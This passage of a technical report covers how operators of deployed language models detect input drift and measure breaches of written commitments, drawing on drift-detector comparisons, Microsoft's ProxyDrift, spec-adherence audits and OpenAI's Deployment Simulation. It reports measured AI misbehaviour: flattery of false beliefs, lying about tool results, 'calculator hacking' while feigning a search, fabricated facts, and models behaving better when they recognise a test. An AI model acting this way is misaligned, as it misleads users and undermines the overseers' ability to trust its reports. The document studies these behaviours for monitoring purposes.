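The drift's total variation distance also grows in proportion to ε, so as long as the new source stays the same, doubling the drift doubles the change in every violation rate. But the quantity in brackets differs between commitments. In the earlier worked example, drawing another tenth of the traffic from emotional support would add about 0.36 points to the rate of flattery and take 0.06 points off the rate of false claims about tool use. If the new traffic were coding requests instead, a drift of similar size would move both rates in the opposite direction.

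Real shifts come from many sources, and Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of detectors on benign and harmful shifts shows how badly size can then mislead. They had set each detector to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing had shifted. Averaging the published alarm rates for five of the detectors over the seven shifts of each kind gives:

| Detector | Alarm rate, benign shifts | Alarm rate, harmful shifts |
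|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 64% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |
| MMD | 83% | 94% |
| The model's confidence in its answers | 55% | 95% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' detector, on the better of two models | 43% | 95% |

Mahalanobis distance raised more alarms on the benign shifts than on the harmful ones. It raised an alarm every time on a shift in credit-default data that lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, but only 18 percent of the time on Waterbirds, where accuracy fell by 11.6 points. The model's confidence did much better, probably because it reflects both how unusual an input is and how the model handles it. Nguyen and colleagues chose their own detector's learning rate using known shifts, though a fixed rate did about as well on average.

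However, this experiment defines "benign" generously, as any shift that lowers accuracy by less than 4.8 points. That threshold comes from a statistical bound for samples of 1,280 examples, below which a fall in accuracy could be chance. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 4.5 points in five of the seven benign shifts. If a model breaks a commitment in 0.4 percent of replies, an increase of 4.5 percentage points would mean about twelve times as many violations. An operator who cares about rare violations might have wanted some of the alarms that the experiment counted as false.

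### A change in risk that the drift measure barely registered

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested whether drift predicts trouble from one prompt to the next. Their method puts a threshold on a risk score, such as the probability that a reply is toxic, and counts any score above the threshold as a violation. The threshold is roughly the quantile of past scores at level 1 − a, and a changes after every reply:

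new a = a + 0.02 × (0.1 − e),

where e is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation lowers a by 0.018, which raises the threshold. A reply without one raises a by 0.002. These balance when one reply in ten is a violation, so the long-run rate settles at 10 percent whatever the prompts are.

Their drift measure is the average distance between the embedding of the current prompt and those of earlier prompts, with more weight on earlier prompts that resemble the current one. It therefore measures how unusual a single prompt is, whereas MAUVE compares whole samples.

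Opoku and Banahene tried it on three sets of real outputs from small models. GPT-2 and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters continued the same 4,000 prompts, and classifiers scored the continuations for toxicity. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 2,565 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its risk on each question was one minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. They grouped the prompts into four blocks, by toxicity or by subject area, and ran the blocks in all 24 possible orders.

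| Model and risk | Violation rate in the tenth of steps with most drift, minus the rate elsewhere | AUC of drift for violations | Correlation between jump in drift and later violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, toxicity | −4.4 points | 0.433 | −0.63 |
| Qwen 0.5B, toxicity | −2.7 points | 0.437 | −0.66 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | +2.4 points | 0.515 | −0.25 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation came with more drift than a randomly chosen non-violation, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1. In all three sets, larger jumps in drift at the start of a block went with lower violation rates over the next 150 steps.

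Before analysing the drift data, Opoku and Banahene decided to count drift as predictive of violations if, on at least one of the three sets, the difference in the first column reached 2 points and exceeded two standard errors, or the AUC reached 0.55. MMLU met the first condition, so drift was predictive under their rule. They report this result but do not rely on it, because the rule had not allowed for the sign reversing on the toxicity data. They conclude that drift measures how much a prompt differs from earlier prompts and is not "an alarm for validity".

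The negative correlations are not strong enough evidence to conclude that large drifts make a model safer. Both toxicity sets use the same prompts in the same orders, so they are not independent. When Opoku and Banahene counted violations with a simpler method that used only recent scores, the correlations shrank to between −0.38 and −0.15, and the one for MMLU was indistinguishable from zero. The data also don't support the idea that larger drifts bring more violations.

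One reason is that the drift measure hardly moved when the blocks changed. On the toxicity prompts, it averaged 1.354 in the 20 steps before a change and 1.362 in the 25 steps after it. Embeddings of unit length are about 1.41 apart when they are unrelated, so nearly every prompt already looked unrelated to the ones before it. The risk varied much more between blocks. A tenth of GPT-2's continuations had toxicity scores above 0.004 in the mildest block and above 0.583 in the most toxic one. Opoku and Banahene point out that sentence embeddings group prompts by topic, but a prompt's risk depends only weakly on its topic.

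### What the experiments counted as harm

The results also differ because the studies measured different outcomes, and none measured how often a model broke a written rule. In Seegmiller and Preum's test, GPT-4o was instructed to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. On those criteria, a reply might win by flattering a false belief or lose by correctly refusing a request. The test also used only the first message of each English conversation in a version of WildChat that excludes toxic conversations, so it included few of the requests that safety commitments are meant for and no long conversations.

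An overall preference can also hide a change in one kind of behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model, rather than its inputs, changed. The change was concentrated in particular dimensions of behaviour, and a single score across all dimensions would have missed it.

Opoku and Banahene counted individual violations, but they used a threshold that rises when replies become more toxic, until the violation rate is back at 10 percent. Only 4.1 percent of GPT-2's continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity, while about 10 percent counted as violations, so the classifier rated most violations as probably not toxic. When they sorted the prompts from mildest to most toxic, 30.5 percent of scores exceeded a threshold fixed at the start, but only 10.1 percent exceeded the adjusting one. A written commitment is more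 like the fixed threshold, because it doesn't loosen when a model breaks it more often.

Model size may also matter, but these experiments cannot show how. Seegmiller and Preum's 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the 7-billion one, but it faced an opponent of its own size, so it could have handled unfamiliar prompts much better and still lost as often. All the language models in these experiments are far smaller than those behind current commercial chatbots, and GPT-2 was not trained to follow rules.

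Monitoring the replies instead of the prompts can still miss failures. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation even when the tasks got no harder, and none of the signals tested gave a usable warning. Between turns 6 and 15, accuracy halved while a measure of how consistent the replies were rose. The replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so a monitor could easily report that the model was working well.

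### Alarms in working practice

Engineers who run simpler machine-learning systems have the same difficulty. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations, including banks and online retailers. In five of the groups, participants could easily detect shifts but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. Leest and colleagues observe that neither the source nor the size of a change shows whether anyone needs to step in.

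Monitoring more things did not resolve the question, and it produced many false alarms in two groups. One team had started acting on a shift only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a column and the distribution of the model's predictions. Four groups tracked customer segments separately. This once helped a team recognise an internal fault, because every segment had changed at the same time. Teams still mostly relied on analysts and other colleagues who knew the business to explain a shift.

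The focus groups show what people find difficult, but they don't measure how often alarms are wrong. They also concerned models that output a score or a decision, and six of the seven groups relied on summaries of those outputs to detect problems. A chatbot's replies have no such natural summary, so an operator who wanted to copy the team that combines signals would need a separate measure for each commitment alongside the drift alarm.

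### A test with separate commitments

None of these experiments exposed a single deployed language model to drifts of several sizes and kinds and counted violations of several written rules before and after. Researchers could do this fairly simply by keeping the model and its system prompt fixed and mixing growing shares of long conversations, new languages or emotional-support requests into ordinary traffic. Graders would then judge the replies against each rule. The results would show how steeply each rule's violation rate rises or falls with each kind of drift, and whether any single measure of drift size predicts violations across all kinds.

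Such a test may be missing partly because it would require so many judgements. Checking ten commitments in 1,000 replies at each of five sizes of drift, in each of four directions, would take 200,000 judgements. Even then, if the model broke a commitment in 0.4 percent of replies, each set of 1,000 would contain only about four violations, too few to tell a doubling of that rate from chance.

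## Describing what changed and matching it to written rules

To choose which commitments to check after a drift alarm, an operator needs a description of the new traffic in words and a way to match it to the rules. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, argue that knowing that data have changed isn't enough, and that people make better decisions when they understand how. Some methods describe traffic by sorting conversations into predefined categories, while others have a language model write a description from examples.

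### Counting labels from a fixed list

Microsoft built a system called ProxyDrift for the assistant in its office software, where privacy rules stop engineers from reading what users type. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system replaces each interaction with labels along 21 dimensions. A language model inside the protected environment labels 17 of the dimensions, and ordinary software determines the other four, such as language and word count. Only the labels leave the environment. The request "Make me a wedding budget in Excel by tonight" might be labelled as document creation, informal, high urgency, spreadsheet, lifestyle, English and under ten words.

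Each day the system counts how often every value occurs. To compare production traffic with a test set, it computes a Jensen–Shannon distance for each dimension. If p_i and o_i are the shares of value i in the two samples, and m_i is the average of p_i and o_i, then

JSD = √( [½ Σ p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ o_i ln(o_i/m_i)] / ln 2 ).

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the samples have no value in common. Levit and colleagues preferred it to other distances because it reacts strongly when a value is common in one sample and missing from the other. The distance is 0.287 for the shift from coding to emotional support in the earlier worked example.

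A figure like 0.287 is hard to interpret alone, so the system calibrates it against chance. It shuffles one sample's shares among the values 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The alignment score is then

a = max(0, 1 − distance / average shuffled distance).

Three slices can be ordered in six ways, and the average distance of those orders is 0.424. The score is therefore 1 − 0.287/0.424, or about 0.32. Levit and colleagues call any score below a third "bad".

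The last step combines the dimensions into one total. Experts give each dimension a weight for its importance, and the system then reduces the weight of dimensions that repeat information. It goes through them in order of weight times entropy, a measure of how evenly a dimension's values are spread. For each dimension i, it adds up the overlap with all the earlier ones:

overlap = Σ MI(i, j) / H_i
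new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − 0.8 × overlap).

MI(i, j) is the mutual information, or how much knowing dimension j reduces uncertainty about dimension i, and H_i is the entropy of i. Word count and character count, for instance, measure nearly the same thing. If their overlap were 0.9, whichever came second would keep 28 percent of its weight. The total is the weighted average of the alignment scores.

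An operator worried about commitments should read the separate scores before the total. If 21 dimensions had equal weight and no overlap, and one fell from 1 to 0.3 while the rest stayed perfect, the total would still be 0.97. The expert weights also reflect a single judgement of what matters, for example that a change in users' intent is more serious than a change in formality. The language dimension would matter most for a commitment to reply in the user's language, so each commitment would need its own weights.

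Levit and colleagues tried the score on a week of requests for Excel files in April 2026. The test set that Microsoft's staff had assembled by hand over the years scored 0.284 against this traffic. Two synthetic sets of about 1,000 records, which the researchers had drawn to match the traffic, scored 0.897 and 0.917. Those high scores are unsurprising, since the score compares the synthetic sets with the same distributions that produced them. But the product's measured quality also fell on a more realistic test set. On a scale of 1 to 5, a language model judge's rating for accuracy fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on a matched one, and its rating for reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44.

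This is a real example of how the mix of inputs can hide weaknesses, though it compares traffic with a test set rather than one month's traffic with the next. Accuracy and reliability are also broad measures of quality, not written rules.

How much the labels can reveal depends on the list of possible values. Levit and colleagues tested their list by having a language model write requests from 450 label records and then labelling those requests. The average distance between the original and new labels was 0.282 on a scale from 0 to 1. After they rewrote definitions and merged values that the model confused, the distance fell to 0.158. Common emotions usually kept their original label, but rarer ones such as uncertainty tended to be relabelled as "neutral".

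The list suits software that makes documents. Its named emotions are enthusiasm, curiosity, frustration, impatience, confusion and uncertainty, so a message from someone in despair would probably be labelled "other". An operator whose model is meant to refer people in crisis to help would want a label for signs of crisis, even if it rarely applied. Operators could choose labels by writing down the situation in which each commitment applies.

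### Why user ratings are a poor guide to broken commitments

ProxyDrift also links labels to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could in principle show which changes in traffic do harm. Levit and colleagues tested whether each dimension helped to predict the rating in 5,293 interactions. Seven dimensions, including sentiment, intent and word count, reliably improved the prediction, but only slightly. Individual values within a dimension were more informative. Requests that expressed frustration drew a thumbs-down 93 percent of the time, and requests for a summary drew a thumbs-up 51 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for all requests. The paper's description of its data gives a different overall figure, apparently because it swaps the numbers for two data sets. A frustrated user may have been unhappy before the assistant replied.

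The same approach helped engineers find a fault in how Copilot answers questions about Excel files. Users were more often dissatisfied when a question depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling, although none of the four differences was statistically significant by the usual standard. Engineers then found that, to save space, the software left some of this information out of the text it gave the model. They put formulas, filter settings and other details back in and retried five failed questions of each kind. In this small test, the new version answered eight of the twenty questions successfully: three about formulas, two about filters, two about styling and one about charts.

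Many broken commitments are harder for users to notice than an obviously wrong total. If a coding assistant says it ran the tests when it didn't, the reply looks the same as an honest one. If a chatbot flatters a user's false belief, the user may be pleased.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai by "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In a separate sample of ordinary traffic, the most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, in which the assistant agreed with what the user already thought.

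Ratings were also above average where the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements, and these users often expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give a thumbs-down only when they notice the harm. The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Still, an operator who relied on ratings could see them improve while flattery became more common.

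### Having a language model describe the difference

A fixed list can't describe a change its designers didn't foresee. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, introduced an open-ended alternative with two parts, a proposer and a verifier.

First, a classifier is trained to tell the two groups of texts apart, and the system uses it to pick typical examples of each. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, then reads five texts from each group and completes a sentence about how the second group differs. Repeating this with different examples gives 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is longer in sentence length". Ten texts are too few to support a claim about thousands, so a second model checks every candidate on 400 random pairs, each with one text from each group, by judging which text fits the description better. The system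 ranks the candidates by how often the second group's text fits better, where 50 percent is chance, and returns the top five.

On 54 pairs of text collections that people had already described, the smaller GPT-3 model alone produced a matching or nearly matching description 7 percent of the time. This rose to 31 percent with a verifier trained for the task, to 61 percent when the proposer was trained as well, and to 76 percent when the larger GPT-3 was used as the proposer. These models are very weak by current standards, and a current model can read hundreds of texts at once.

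Better models don't remove the difficulty with small changes, however. Suppose a property holds for a share p of the old texts and q of the new ones. Even a perfect verifier then gives the right description a score of only

½ + (q − p)/2.

Emotional support grew from 2 to 22 percent of traffic, which gives its description a score of 0.60. Chance variation with 400 pairs is about 0.01, so the description would stand out. If crisis conversations grew from 0.05 to 0.5 percent, the score would be 0.502, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The proposer would probably never suggest that description either, because five random recent conversations have only a 2.5 percent chance of including a crisis, compared with a 71 percent chance of including at least one conversation about emotional support. Choosing typical examples instead of random ones makes a crisis more likely to appear only if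 the classifier has learned to recognise crises.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare two collections of texts by running every text, rather than a handful of examples, through a language model. A network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks the model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs, and about 61,500 have a written label. The researchers calculate the share of texts in which each feature is active, subtract one collection's shares from the other's, and look at the largest differences. A language model condenses these into at most ten descriptions, and another checks each description against all the texts.

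On average, the descriptions captured larger confirmed differences than those from two systems that use language models as proposers, and those systems cost two to eight times as much to run. In one comparison, xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. Like most of the comparisons, this one examined models' replies rather than users' requests, but the method accepts any text.

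The texts had to be shorter than 2,048 tokens, which rules out long conversations. About 4,000 features had no label, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire, the company that supplied the autoencoder, had removed many features related to harmful content. An operator would want those features for safety rules. Ranking by the size of the difference would also put crisis conversations, up by 0.45 points, far below emotional support, up by 20 points. An operator could add a second ranking by ratio, which would put a tenfold rise near the top.

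A description of the inputs can also suggest what will go wrong, as Zhong and colleagues found with a collection of spam messages. Their system reported that the spam contained more hyperlinks. They took ten of their own harmless messages that contained links and gave them to a classifier trained on the collection. It classified all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. The researchers got this hypothesis from the description, and needed the test to show that links caused errors.

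### A table of slices against commitments

Once an operator has a description such as "more people want emotional support", they need to match it to the rules. A simple way to do this is to make a table with a row for each slice and a column for each commitment. Each cell holds the share of conversations in that slice where the situation covered by that commitment arises. A language model can fill in the table by reading a sample of conversations with the list of rules and naming the rules that apply to each conversation.

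For the three slices and three commitments of the worked example, with invented shares, the result might be:

| Commitment | Coding | General | Emotional support | All traffic before | All traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false claims about tool use | 60% | 10% | 5% | 44.9% | 33.9% |
| No flattery of false beliefs | 5% | 10% | 30% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| Reply in the user's language | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

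The last two columns weight each slice by its share of traffic. They put flattery at the top of the list to check, which is correct in this example, and the operator needed no graded replies to get there. But the size of the effect is wrong. The situation arises 1.7 times as often as before, while violations tripled. The table leaves out how often the model breaks the rule once the situation has arisen. For a slice s and a commitment c,

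violation rate = (share of conversations that call on c) × (share of those in which the model breaks c).

In the example, the model goes along with a false belief 13 percent of the time in support conversations and 4 percent of the time in coding ones. The language rule, by contrast, applies to every conversation, so ranking rules by relevance alone would always put it first, even though the model breaks it only once in a thousand replies.

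Real traffic varies at least this much between slices. In 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, *Who's in Charge?* found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8 percent of those on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those on health. The rate was below 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. These figures are like one row of such a table, except that they cover a broad harm instead of a written rule and take replies into account.

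The study also gives a reason to refill the table regularly. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the riskiest subjects became more common among rated conversations (a mix effect), and the rates within those subjects also rose. The researchers could not attribute the rise to a single cause, because Anthropic released new models during that year and the people who leave ratings may have changed.

Some rules are hard to include in a table based on requests. For example, the rule on honest tool use applies only if the model calls a tool, which a labeller can't always tell from the request. Conversations in which two rules conflict also cause problems. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. In scenarios where models gave very different answers, it was 5 to 13 times as common for all five models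 to break the Spec. Many of these scenarios set one principle against another. A labeller that names only the most relevant rule would miss such conflicts, so the table should also record pairs of rules that apply together. Operators could also send a sample of prompts from a new slice to several models and first review those on which the models disagree.

### Splitting a specification into testable statements

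Measuring the second factor in the formula, how often the model breaks a rule when it applies, requires replies from the model. Ahmed and colleagues developed a way to write suitable prompts for their September 2025 audit, SpecEval. They split three developers' published documents into single statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier Google research chatbot. A language model then proposed scenarios where each statement might matter. For the statement that the model should be "rationally optimistic", one scenario was a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.

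The model then wrote prompts for each scenario. GPT-4.1 answered them, and a judge scored the results from 1 to 5, which guided the next round of prompts. Ahmed and colleagues kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores to draw out both good and bad replies, and checked a small random sample by hand. They put the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models. A judge then marked each answer as adhering to the statement or not, given examples of replies that follow it and replies that don't.

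The main result used each company's model as both the test subject and the judge. Anthropic's model followed Anthropic's statements 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's model followed OpenAI's statements 75.9 percent of the time, and Google's model followed the Sparrow rules 64 percent of the time. The selection deliberately included prompts that had produced bad replies, so these figures don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. GPT-4.1's replies also guided the search, so the prompts may be especially hard for OpenAI's models. With 20 prompts per statement, a score of 80 percent for one statement has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. OpenAI's test suite has fewer than three prompts per clause, so it is even less able to identify a rule that a model follows poorly.

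To check the judging, Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got scores close to those from each company's own judge. But judges that agree can still share a mistake. Most models scored badly on OpenAI's statement about preventing imminent harm, under which the model should state its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When the researchers read the judges' explanations, they found replies marked as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Those verdicts followed the statement's wording but not its purpose. An operator who saw only the score would have put this rule near the top of the list for the wrong reason.

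Later work has divided the documents into finer rules and used harder tests. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and uses an automated auditor to pressure the model over many turns. Violation rates fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting. The remaining failures clustered in a few situations, such as a user asking whether they are talking to an AI when the operator has given the model a human persona. An operator whose persona-based products are growing might therefore check whether the model follows the rule about admitting to being an AI.

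Most operators can't afford such an audit and would benefit from the developer's results. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the research institute GovAI, proposes that developers report test results for each behaviour in their specification, and for each sub-behaviour where the specification lists them, and that they keep publishing adherence figures after release.

### Aiming the tests at a slice that has grown

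SpecEval's prompts cover each statement in general. No published study appears to have applied its procedure to a slice because that slice's share of traffic had grown, so the following steps are inferred from SpecEval's design. The operator would give the test writer each statement and a description of the slice, and ask for scenarios that fit both. If the slice is emotional support and the statement is about flattery, one scenario might be a user who is convinced, on thin evidence, that all their friends secretly dislike them. The operator would also write prompts for the same statement outside the slice, run both sets through the deployed model with its real system prompt, and have a judge mark the replies.

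Multiplying each result by the matching cell of the table gives a rough violation rate. Commitments then rank by

growth in the slice's share × (violation rate inside the slice − violation rate outside it).

Testing 20 prompts inside the slice and 20 outside for each of OpenAI's 225 clauses takes 9,000 judgements, a fifth of the number needed to grade 200 real support conversations on every clause. Targeted prompts also find violations faster. The model in the example flatters a false belief in 4 percent of support conversations, so 20 random conversations have a 44 percent chance of containing no violation. When a false belief comes up, the model flatters it 13 percent of the time, so 20 prompts that each include one have only a 6 percent chance of producing no violation.

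An operator who isn't allowed to read the traffic could write the prompts from labels, as Microsoft does. ProxyDrift first records which dimensions tend to go together, then draws combinations of labels that preserve these links. Drawing each label independently would produce oddities such as a legal document in a casual tone. A language model turns each combination into a request. Levit and colleagues asked another model to pick out the synthetic requests from a mixed set of 200. It was right 54 percent of the time, or 65 percent when given a list of telltale signs.

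Even realistic test prompts are not a sample of what users send. A test writer who has just read a rule may make the situation it covers more obvious than users do, which may make it easier for the model to recognise. The judge's mistakes also affect the results, and they may be more frequent on unfamiliar inputs. The results are best used to decide which commitments to measure on real conversations.

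### Rules that break where their subject never appears

All of this assumes that a labeller can tell from a conversation which rules are at stake. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or writing code. If an incidental feature, perhaps a style of formatting, is common in one collection, the model may learn to produce that collection's behaviour whenever the feature appears. The researchers built a tool that searches for such failures and found them in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. With a second tool, they traced many failures of Tülu 3, whose training data are public, to specific patterns in those data.

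Jiang and colleagues found a harmless case in the same model, which added the phrase "I hope it is correct" when maths problems had a particular format. The subject of the problems gave no reason to expect this. If a format could trigger flattery or a needless refusal in the same way, the rule against that behaviour would be at risk in a slice where its subject never came up. A labeller would mark the cell as irrelevant, and the operator would write no tests for it.

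A labeller can also miss a situation that is present in a conversation. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet might mention in passing that they are putting their affairs in order because they won't be around next month. A labeller that sorts by topic would file this under office work. If the deployed model also misses the remark, it will omit the crisis referral in the same conversations that the table leaves out.

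Operators can test for both problems by grading some conversations from cells marked as irrelevant. If a grader finds no violations in 300 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, by a standard rule for zero counts. A sample of that size is enough to catch frequent violations but could miss rare ones. In a slice with 22 percent of traffic, a 1 percent violation rate would add 0.22 percentage points to the overall rate, more than half of the 0.36 points that flattery contributed before the drift.

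When a violation turns up in such a cell, the operator can change one feature of the prompt at a time and rerun it, as Zhong and colleagues did with hyperlinks. If changing only the formatting removes the violation, the slice to watch is all prompts with the original formatting, whatever their topic.

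## Measuring each commitment on the new traffic

To measure a violation rate on current traffic, an operator has to grade replies to real conversations rather than to purpose-written prompts. The largest published trial of this approach is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI built to forecast how a new model will behave after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced the method in June, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full experiments. One part of the error analysis kept the model fixed and changed only the conversations, which is the comparison an operator needs after a drift alarm.

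### Replaying real conversations

The researchers first draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. For each message, they keep only the conversation up to that point, called the prefix, and the new model writes the next reply. Because they draw messages rather than conversations, a conversation with 300 user messages has 300 chances of being selected. A prefix that ends late in such a conversation contains nearly all of it.

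Graders judge only the new reply. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed grading prompt to check for each. Eleven kinds are disallowed content or harmful treatment of the user, such as unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern honesty. Some resemble the commitments in the earlier worked example: "lying about tools" covers replies that misstate or invent a tool's results, and "mental health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. After release, the same graders check the model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the rates of misbehaviour before and after release.

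The sample contained about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excluded conversations with attachments, business accounts and all API traffic, so it contained no traffic from operators who build their own products on OpenAI's models.

Models rarely take real prefixes for tests. This is a clear advantage over invented prompts, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100 percent of transcripts from conventional test suites.

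### How close the forecasts came

For the main trial, GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers then compared the results with two weeks of GPT-5.4's real traffic in March. They registered their forecasts before release and revised them afterwards, when they had improved the simulation, but before looking at the real outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

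| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. The simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose.

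Williams and colleagues mostly express errors as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10, a forecast of 15 or 6.67 is a 1.5-fold error. OpenAI reports that the median error across the releases studied was 1.5-fold.

An easier task is to predict whether a rate will rise or fall. OpenAI already had a test for this, called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate for one of these kinds changed at least 1.5-fold. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism, where its measured failure rate stayed at zero for every model and so gave no direction. Without extremism, Deployment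 Simulation's lead is much smaller, with 9 correct out of 10 against 7.

On average, the simulation scored no better than a forecast that each rate would stay the same, though it came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The score measures how probable each forecast made the number of cases later observed, and a few frequent behaviours dominate it. The simulation gained nearly as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking decided the result against it. An earlier version of the comparison favoured the simulation because the researchers had mistakenly entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

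In 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation came closer to the real rate than assuming no change did. Williams and colleagues stress this result because large changes matter most for release decisions. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to look worse on cases chosen because the rate changed.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulated environment. They had generated replies with different software from the software that serves users, and have since fixed the mismatch.

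### Changing the conversations and keeping the model

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. They write X→Y for model X answering prefixes from conversations with model Y. Three comparisons then separate the sources of error:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| 5.4→5.4 against GPT-5.4 in real use | The simulated environment |
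| 5.4→5.2 against 5.4→5.4 | The source of the prefixes |
| 5.4→5.2 against GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

The middle row isolates input drift, because the model, environment and graders are the same and only the conversations differ. Roughly two months of drift changed the measured rates of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour by at most about 2.5-fold, which would have been the largest error if the simulated environment had been perfect. This is far less than 21-fold, but an operator who can tolerate only a doubling would still want to know about it.

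The figure has several limitations. GPT-5.4's prefixes contain its own earlier replies, and its users may already have adapted to it, so part of the difference between the two sets of conversations comes from the new model. Some counts are also tiny. The extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to two or three replies in 200,000, and chance alone can easily produce a 2.5-fold ratio from counts that small. The paper also describes no major new tool or product arriving between the two samples, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

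The errors from the environment and the prefixes can also cancel. If drift doubled a rate and the simulation halved it, the forecast would look perfect. This matters less for the middle comparison, because a bias that multiplies both simulated rates by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. But if the simulation almost never produces a behaviour, as happened with calculator hacking, there are too few cases to show any drift.

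An operator can use the same design when the model and the traffic have both changed. Writing r for the violation rate,

total change = [r(new→new) − r(new→old)] + [r(new→old) − r(old→old)].

The first bracket is the effect of the inputs and the second is the effect of the model. Suppose the old model flattered false beliefs in 0.36 percent of replies to the old traffic, and the new model does so in 0.30 percent of replies to the old traffic and 0.90 percent of replies to the new. The total rise is 0.54 points, of which the inputs contribute 0.60 and the model −0.06. Someone who saw only the total might have withdrawn the update, even though it lowered the rate on the old traffic.

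If the model, its system prompt and its tools have all stayed the same, the operator can grade a sample of logged replies from each period and take the difference between the scores, without generating new replies. If any of these has changed, regenerating replies becomes useful because it runs both periods' conversations through the same version of the system.

### Movement while one model is in use

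Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour while a single model was in use. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's use than it changed between models. New models brought the larger changes only for the kinds that varied most.

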